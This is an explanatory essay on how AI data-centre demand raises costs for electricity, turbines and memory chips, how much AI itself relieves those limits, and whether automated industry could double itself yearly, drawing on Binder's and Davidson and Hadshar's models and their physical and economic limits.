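A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so selling more electricity lowers the cost per unit, unless the utility has to spend too much on new lines and plants. For example, a hypothetical utility with fixed costs of $600 million a year and sales of 10 TWh has a fixed cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 TWh a year. If the existing lines and plants can supply it, the fixed cost falls to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility has to spend $200 million a year on new lines and plants, it rises to about 6.7 cents. It stays at 6 cents if the new spending is $120 million a year.

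Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle found that American states with faster growth in electricity demand between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. But prices can rise sharply when spare capacity runs out. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants in advance to be available. The price of these payments rose from $29 per megawatt-day to $270 for the year starting in June 2025. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's $14.7 billion cost to data centres. Some of those data centres had not yet been built, so the households that share this cost are paying for a shortage that may not fully materialise.

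Buyers of power plants face higher prices too. GE Vernova expects the average price per kilowatt of its gas turbines to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews. Strong demand in the United States and the Middle East also leaves fewer turbines for early delivery elsewhere, according to the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026). Data centres may therefore delay new power plants on other continents, including in countries with frequent power cuts.

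The clearest effect on consumers is in memory chips. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips that move data very quickly. Spencer and Singh report that producing it takes three times as much silicon wafer capacity as producing the same amount of ordinary memory. If a factory that makes 100 units of ordinary memory switches 30% of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory, it then makes 70 ordinary units and 10 high-bandwidth ones. Its total output falls by a fifth, although it uses as many wafers as before.

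Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027. Supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half the available memory capacity, according to IDC. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments to fall about 14%, according to a forecast that Android Authority reported on December 3, 2026. It expects sales of cheap phones to fall most, with about 180 million phones selling for under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025.

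### Does AI also relieve these limits?

The largest gains so far have come from making AI itself more efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Total consumption has kept rising, however, because people have responded by using AI more and for harder tasks. Generating video or running agents, for example, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

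AI can also find spare capacity in existing computers. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had found a better way to assign jobs to Google's machines. The gain Google measured in normal operation was small, averaging 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. That is like adding 7 megawatts of computers for every gigawatt already running, without new permits, transformers or electrical work.

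Data centres that can cut their power use when demand peaks might be connected to the grid sooner. A grid has to meet demand on the few hottest or coldest days of the year, and has spare capacity at most other times. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, software from Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours. It did this by slowing or postponing less urgent jobs, while keeping the others running at an acceptable speed. If a 1.2-gigawatt campus could do the same, it would free 300 megawatts when the grid needed it. A utility that could guarantee only 900 megawatts on days of peak demand might then connect the campus years sooner.

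Researchers at Duke University estimated that American grids could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% at the right times. Their calculation leaves out limits on individual power lines. The Phoenix cluster was also tiny. Owners of expensive chips lose money whenever they slow them down, so they will agree to cut consumption only if an earlier grid connection is worth more to them than the loss.

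Other uses of AI speed up a task but have not yet added any power supply. MISO, the grid operator for much of the American Midwest, tested a program called SUGAR on a grid-connection study that its staff had already finished. The program reproduced the results in about ten days, while the original study took nearly two years. SUGAR mostly automates conventional calculations, so AI could explain only part of the speed-up. Faster studies help developers drop bad projects early, but if a study finds that a project needs a new substation, the developer still has to wait for someone to build it.

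The saving on permits looks smaller. OpenAI and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested AI agents on drafting sections of federal environmental reviews, and estimated in 2026 that the agents could cut drafting time by up to 15%. If drafting takes six months of a two-year review, that saves less than a month. The rest of the review time goes on field surveys, public comments, negotiation between agencies and sometimes lawsuits. Many data centres on private land don't need a federal environmental review, although the power lines that serve them may need one.

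A licence for a nuclear reactor does not guarantee a working plant. Idaho National Laboratory began using Microsoft's AI in 2025 to assemble the safety documents that reactor developers submit to regulators. The American company NuScale filed about 12,000 pages of such documents for its small reactor design, and regulators finished their technical review in 2020 after about three and a half years. NuScale's first planned customers cancelled their project in 2023 after its expected costs had risen sharply. Even an instant review would not have made the power affordable. Data centre companies have since signed agreements covering 45 gigawatts of small reactors, but the IEA expects the first of them only around 2030.

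Google's researchers reported in 2021 that AI could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google used the method for its own AI chips. Other researchers disputed the comparison and found that older optimisation programs could match or beat the method in their tests. A better layout does not shorten the two years needed to open a chip factory, but it can increase the supply of computing if each chip does more work with the same silicon and power.

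Exploration using AI has produced some physical results. KoBold Metals uses AI to choose where to drill at Mingomba, a large copper deposit in Zambia that earlier companies had found, and hopes to start mining in the 2030s. In 2025 the American company Zanskar reported using AI to find an underground heat source in Nevada with no hot springs or steam at the surface, and it confirmed the find by drilling. Choosing drilling sites better can save money, since a dry geothermal well can cost millions of dollars. Developers still have to drill production wells, build a plant and join the same queue for a grid connection as other power projects.

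Fusion is the furthest from supplying electricity. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place, and a controller must adjust those fields thousands of times a second. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center showed that a neural network trained in simulation could control all 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak and hold the plasma in several shapes. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used AI on a tokamak in San Diego to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it. These are laboratory results on a control problem that fusion plants will have to solve. The plants will also need materials that survive years of neutron damage and a supply of tritium fuel, and they will have to sell electricity at a competitive price.

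AlphaEvolve's 0.7% is the only gain in capacity already in use, and it is far smaller than the growth in demand. Most of the other results are recent, and some could matter a good deal in the 2030s. In the next few years, data centre developers will probably get more power by accepting flexible connections than from AI that speeds up their paperwork.

### Infrastructure change or investment boom?

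Some argue that AI is already transforming infrastructure because it leads companies to build power plants, substations and factories that would not otherwise exist. The IEA thinks the AI boom could speed up innovation in electricity if spending continues and governments support it. Data centre operators now help pay for long-lasting batteries, next-generation geothermal plants and new reactor designs, all of which need early customers willing to pay more.

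The opposing view is that any sufficiently popular investment would do the same. Railways in the 1840s and optical fibre in the 1990s attracted far more money than early revenues justified. By this argument, the spending reflects what investors expect AI to earn and is weak evidence of what AI can do. Investors have become more cautious since late 2025, according to Spencer and Singh, and AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt that year. Fortune (2026) quotes analysts who expected growth in the largest developers' spending to slow in 2026. More than 60% of respondents to the law firm Foley's industry survey, the *2026 Data Center Development Report* (2026), expected a correction by 2030, although only 5% thought the industry would fail to meet demand for computing.

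The two views are compatible because the new substations exist whatever investors' reasons were, and a boom can change infrastructure permanently. So far, though, demand from AI has made turbines, memory and some grid capacity more expensive.

If demand for AI fell sharply, the computers would lose their value first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion (68%) is for computing hardware. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 30–40% a year. At that rate, a five-year-old chip needs roughly four to five times as much electricity as a new one for the same work, so few people would pay full price to run it.

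The other $14 billion buys land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. Some of this would suit other users, but few factories need a hall that can cool 100 kilowatts per cabinet. The most useful assets left behind would probably be the power lines, substations and generating plants outside the site, which can serve any customer for decades. Their value would depend on location. Other customers would soon use a new line to a growing city, but they might not use one to a remote campus, and households could end up paying for that line unless the developer had signed a contract like AEP Ohio's.

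If AI companies bought less than expected, unfilled orders would leave very little infrastructure behind, because a company can give up a reserved turbine slot and a connection request is only an application. American demand for gas turbines collapsed after a boom around 2000 and left manufacturers with too many factories. That experience makes them cautious about expanding now, which keeps the queues long. Some are expanding anyway. Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030, according to Penrod. If AI demand then fell short, utilities everywhere could get transformers sooner and more cheaply.

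## Whether automated industry could multiply itself

In the forecasts by Denain and Rivière, people build the factories and the robots, so the supply of workers would eventually limit growth. If machines could do all the work of making machines, industry could grow as a population does, with each generation producing a larger one. The hypothesis that this could happen very fast is called the industrial explosion.

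Two recent analyses quantify how automated industry might multiply itself. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar sketch three stages the growth might go through. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates its speed from government records of what industries buy from each other.

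### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

At first, people would keep doing the physical work while AI directed them. AI might watch a worker's job through the camera and microphone of a phone they wear, and give advice. Other software would plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. Together these would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10, and they think this increase could happen within a few years.

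This stage needs no new machines, but the estimate looks too high. The factor of three assumes that AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the best. Binder uses narrower figures in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind his article. American plants at the 90th percentile produce about 50% more from the same inputs than average plants, and only about a third of such differences come from things AI could supply, such as good management. That suggests a gain of less than 20%. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* also doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. Tenfold output would also require far more steel and electricity, and giving workers better advice would not provide them.

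Robot factories would come next. No single robot would copy itself. Instead, a network of factories would make parts for machines that make other machines, until together they had reproduced the whole set. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed in two ways:

- American manufacturing produced $2.6 of value in 2022 for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment, so it would need about two years to produce as much capital as it uses. Better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.
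- A humanoid that cost $100,000 and did the work of six people paid $40,000 each would earn its cost in five months. Doubling that fast would mean building new factories within weeks, so they lengthen the figure to one or two years. They then shorten it to about one, because AI would replace the office staff whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar payback argument and adds that outside investors could increase the number of robots faster than the robots' own earnings would allow. But Davidson and Hadshar assume in both of their estimates that owners reinvest everything. In a discussion with readers, one of the two acknowledged that people now consume about 80% of output, and that doubling would take five times as long if this continued.

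The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines on the scale of molecules that could build a very wide range of things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think the number of tiny robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

They expect growth to accelerate on the way there, because industries learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Suppose robots start by doubling once a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, which is their figure for the economy as a whole. The total time approaches

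3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years

After 18 doublings, which would take just under six years, the number of robots would be doubling in less than a week. There are so few robots now that they might manage 18 doublings, but steel mills and power plants could not, since that many would multiply their output by about 260,000. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that equipment with a slower learning curve could limit how fast the robots multiply.

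Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts the fruit fly as proof that physical things can double quickly, but considers it weak evidence about what AI could build. According to the article, almost nobody has worked out how hard it would be for even many very capable AI systems to develop nanotechnology.

| Stage | Claimed speed | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
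| AI-directed workers | About 10 times today's output within a few years | Workers, machines and phones | AI that can supervise whole industries |
| Robot factories | Doubling about once a year | Motors, machine tools and the factories that make them | AI that controls robots as well as people control their bodies |
| Nanotechnology | Doubling in days or weeks | Living cells, as proof that fast copying is possible | The machines themselves |

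Binder's calculation covers the robot factories, the only stage for which there are detailed production data.

### How fast an economy can build itself

Imagine an economy with one product, a machine that makes more machines. If its owners reinvest everything, its growth rate is

g = (1 − a)/b − d

Here *a* is the amount of inputs that production uses up per unit of output, *b* is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. Take *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.1, which are illustrative numbers. Capital of 0.6 then produces 1 unit a year, and half of that goes on inputs. The other half could enlarge the capital by 83%, but 10% of the capital wears out, which leaves growth of 73% a year. If new machines start work at once,

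doubling time = 0.69 ÷ g

or about 11 months. Growth compounds within the year, because machines built in January are already making others in February.

Real economies grow by a few per cent a year, although their machines are productive enough to support much faster growth. Binder explains that people consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be available to staff them.

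A real economy also has many products that depend on one another. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of American steel needs for 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The American government publishes detailed tables, the latest for 2017, along with records of each industry's buildings and equipment.

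In the late 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann published a model of the fastest growth such a system can sustain, as *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) recounts. The problem is to choose which production processes to run, and on what scale, so that the supply of every good grows at the same rate and that rate is as high as possible. In Binder's version, the industries have to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

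where *x* lists each industry's yearly output. *A* gives the materials and services that production uses up, *D* the equipment that replaces what has worn out, and *B* the capital behind each unit of output. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of *g* that balances all the industries at once. With a single industry, the equation reduces to the formula above.

The solution also gives the best mix of industries. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* describes "turnpike" theorems, which show that the best long-term plans mostly follow this path of fastest growth. A planner who wanted a huge number of shoes in 20 years should first build steelworks and machine shops, and switch to shoes near the end.

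### Doubling in about a year

Binder applied this method to 402 American industries, assuming that robots and computers replaced workers and that there was no other new technology. Output could double roughly once a year. If owners reinvested half of it, doubling would take 20 months. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years than one.

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how much each complication slows growth. It uses 398 of the industries and assumes a robot body costs $30,000. Each row of the table adds one complication to those in the rows above.

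| Added to the model | Doubling time with plants run as today | Doubling time with plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 16 months | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 months | 14 months |
| Part of output consumed | 36 months | 26 months |

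The 20-month figure seems to leave out the construction delays. With them, an economy that ran its plants around the clock and reinvested half its output would take more than two years to double.

Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. In the technical series, ten times the robot cost and ten times the computing lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18 with plants running around the clock. Growth would still be very fast, but significantly slower.

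In an economy growing this fast, construction would rise from about 5% of output today to almost 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Making robots would account for only 1.4%.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 16 industrial countries, including the United States, and found doubling times of 1 to 1.8 years, so the result is not specific to American industry.

### The transition from today's economy

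These rates apply once the economy has the right mix of industries. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how it could get there without reducing present consumption, assuming that robots can replace all workers from the start. Machinery and primary metals double within months, because they are now a small share of output and other industries' resources can go into expanding them. Electricity is the slowest of the critical industries to grow, because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital.

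With plants running around the clock and no construction delays, electricity and other utilities take 2.4 years to double. An average construction delay of half a year raises the doubling time to about four years, and an average delay of one year raises it to 5.6 years. Growth then speeds up. In the four-year case, the second doubling takes only about two years, and the number of robots reaches tens of millions within a few years.

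A half-year delay is optimistic, because the average wait for a grid connection in the United States is four years. Robots could shorten the wait by building more transformers and turbines, but they would first have to build the transformer factories.

Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and builders. AI's demand for memory chips has already had this effect on a smaller scale.

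Even modest investment could start the process. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP a year into a separate automated sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. The second investment is 130 times smaller, but the automated sector can make up that difference by doubling about seven times.

### Could AI that does all remote work run robots?

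Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This seems right, because the calculation assumes that machines can do all the work, and even an accurate calculation does not make that assumption more probable.

Binder defines AGI as AI that can do the work people can do at a competitive cost, and wrote in August that current systems were not close to it. He argues that AI able to do every remote job could also run robots, because remote work includes real-time control, spatial reasoning and predicting how objects behave. He notes that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Operating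 a robot through a screen is remote work, so AI that could do all remote work could, by definition, operate robots this way.

But the definition is hard to meet. In 2026 AI is far better at proving theorems than at screwing in light bulbs, so controlling robots may be one of the last remote jobs it learns. AI that only matched a person operating a robot remotely would also be slow at tasks that people do by feel. Binder expects factories to stop using tools made for human fingers, which would make this less of a problem.

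Binder's robots are also much cheaper and faster than today's. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labor paid at $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. A robot that sold at Agility's planned price of $200,000 and worked at half a person's pace would take about 18 months to pay for itself, even if it never stopped.

### Can data from 2017 describe an economy without workers?

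Factories in 2017 employed many people, so Binder's tables include the costs of offices, canteens and payroll services that robots would not need. Part 3 of the series removes these costs, which alone shortens the doubling time to between nine and ten months, including construction delays. Binder is more confident of this change than of the others he considers.

Binder also considers older production methods. The growth rate calculated from the 1947 tables is more than twice the 2017 rate, because older factories used more workers and less machinery for each unit of output. If robots made labour cheap, a steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment could be a better investment than one with five workers and expensive equipment. Combining such changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. The estimate depends on how far builders could cut the cost and lifespan of equipment,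 which he regards as uncertain.

The 2017 data could also make growth look too easy. The records of buildings and equipment are broken down into only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder assumes that every industry in a group needs the same amount of capital per unit of output. This hides any industry that is much harder to expand than the rest of its group. In the discussion of Part 1, a reader suggested that advanced chip factories might be one. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, but that he had not investigated in detail and could be missing a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

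The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, which means assuming that American methods would work for goods now imported. This is a strong assumption for the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Leontief's steel forecast gives little reason for confidence, because it covered an ordinary economy five years ahead.

Another problem is that workers do more than their listed tasks, such as noticing a strange noise or straightening a crooked part. The 2017 output figures include the benefit of this extra work. Robots would have to do it too to keep the machines as productive as they were with workers. Running the plants day and night makes this harder.

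### If one task in twenty stays human

Some essential tasks may be hard to automate, and in the weak-link models such tasks limit growth. Binder replies that people would move to the remaining tasks. Suppose 20 tasks each employ the same number of people, and machines take over 19 of them. If the freed workers all move to the last task, twenty times as many people will be doing it. Production could then grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it runs short of people, and Binder expects AI to learn the last task in the meantime.

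The reply is sound as arithmetic, and it shows that automation does not have to be complete for growth to be very fast. But it fails in several situations:

- **Few people can or will switch.** If only half of the freed workers took up the remaining task, its workforce would grow 10.5-fold. If the task took ten years to learn, it would hardly grow at all in the first few doublings.
- **The task matters more in a growing economy.** Suppose construction stayed entirely human. It is about a twentieth of American output, but about a fifth in Binder's fastest-growing mix. If it also employed a twentieth of workers, twenty times as many builders would support only about fivefold growth.
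- **More people do not speed it up.** Twenty times as many inspectors can check twenty times as many buildings, but they can't make concrete cure faster.
- **The task stays human.** Growth then levels off at about 20 times today's output, unless people find a way to do without the task.

Even the fivefold case would be an enormous change within a few years, so these limits are better arguments against unlimited growth than against a large burst of it.

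### Diminishing returns, ores and energy

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that models of this kind assume away diminishing returns. It criticises an earlier paper, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), but the point applies to Binder too. In the simplest such model,

output = A × capital^α

where A is a constant. Growth continues at a steady rate only if α is exactly 1. At any lower value, each addition to capital yields less, and growth eventually fades.

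How quickly growth slows depends on α. If α is 0.9 and nothing wears out, the growth rate falls by about a fifth after capital has grown tenfold and by half after it has grown a thousandfold. If α is 0.5, the rate falls by more than two thirds after the first tenfold increase. The objection therefore rules out growth at a constant rate forever, but it can rule out the first few doublings only if returns diminish steeply. Limits on land, ores and energy are the most likely reasons they would.

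Metal ores seem a modest obstacle to growth. Copper is the most worrying of the widely used metals. Mines now process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, because the ore is only about 0.5% copper. Binder's estimates suggest that in an economy ten times as large, this would fall to 0.15%, so each tonne would take about 670 tonnes of rock. But mining is a small part of the economy, so even a tenfold rise in the capital needed to mine copper and three similar metals would lower the growth rate only from 79% a year to 77%.

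In rock that contains less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are mostly bound inside ordinary minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper in cables and motors with aluminium, which is abundant, though the motors would be about 30% larger. Binder's series covers rarer materials in less detail. One reader calculated that extracting gold and silver from common rock at today's rate would cost more than the whole economy produces.

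Oil is a tighter limit. About half of the recoverable total remains, roughly 1,500 billion barrels. Binder estimates that building up twice today's capital would use 700–1,000 billion barrels, and that oil could not support an economy five times as large. The one-year doubling time relies on fossil fuels, so industry could sustain it for only a doubling or two unless it switched from oil to gas and coal. Burning those for much longer would badly damage the climate.

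The electrified figures are therefore a better guide to sustained growth. At the costs expected for 2030, an economy powered by nuclear plants would double in about 17 months, and one powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage would double in about 18 months. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours is not enough, so a solar economy would have to build more storage, which would slow its growth.

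A solar panel also has to repay the energy that went into making it before it can power the making of another:

highest possible growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a payback time of about 1.6 years for an industry that generates electricity with today's solar farms. Growth then cannot exceed 64% a year, so doubling takes at least 13 months. Binder also designs a much lighter solar system that needs to last only one year instead of 25. He calculates that it could double in ten days to a month, even with transport delays. No one has built this system, which depends on abundant robots and on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale.

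### Land and pollution

Land becomes scarce sooner than sunlight. By Binder's estimates, his solar design could supply about 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the land on Earth, while the world now uses about 18. Energy use could therefore double only eight or nine times before this design ran out of land. Supplying 100 terawatts would take less than 2% of Earth's land, but people already use or want to protect much of the land on Earth.

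Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that fundamental physical limits would block explosive growth early on. The land estimate is consistent with this, since Earth has ample land for a few doublings. However, the amount of land that would be acceptable to use could be much smaller than the amount available.

Pollution raises a similar problem. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that the main reason climate change is not worse is that most people cannot afford to pollute more. Cheap robot labour would remove that limit. Governments could charge companies for the damage they do, but many charge too little even for carbon dioxide, whose effects scientists have studied for decades. If the economy doubled every year, pollution could cause serious harm before anyone had measured it.

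### Who would buy the output?

Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* makes the same point more formally, arguing that if owners spent all their income on new capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving something like China's empty "ghost cities".

Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is over three doublings, so people's wants would not run out early. But if machines replace most paid work, many people will have little money to spend unless governments or owners share the proceeds.

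Growth could continue without consumer demand if other buyers kept ordering goods. A country in an arms race may want more factories, drones and ships regardless of what its citizens can afford. Consumer demand therefore limits peaceful growth, but it is a weaker limit if governments compete for power.

### Could governments stop it?

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not prevent it. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. A two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth even if they lost the race to build the AI.

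The incentive to go ahead would be strong, but Binder's claim that an automated economy could arise almost anywhere is doubtful. His growth rate comes from about 400 industries expanding together. A small country that welcomed robots would at first have to import chips, machine tools and many other goods, and the few countries that make them could refuse to sell. An agreement among those countries could hold for years, until someone else learned to make the missing goods.

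Governments could also slow automated industry without banning it, by limiting how much land it uses, taxing its pollution or requiring a permit for each power plant. Erdil and Besiroglu find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they consider high confidence in it unwarranted. They list how strongly governments would respond among the main open questions in their paper's summary, along with physical bottlenecks.
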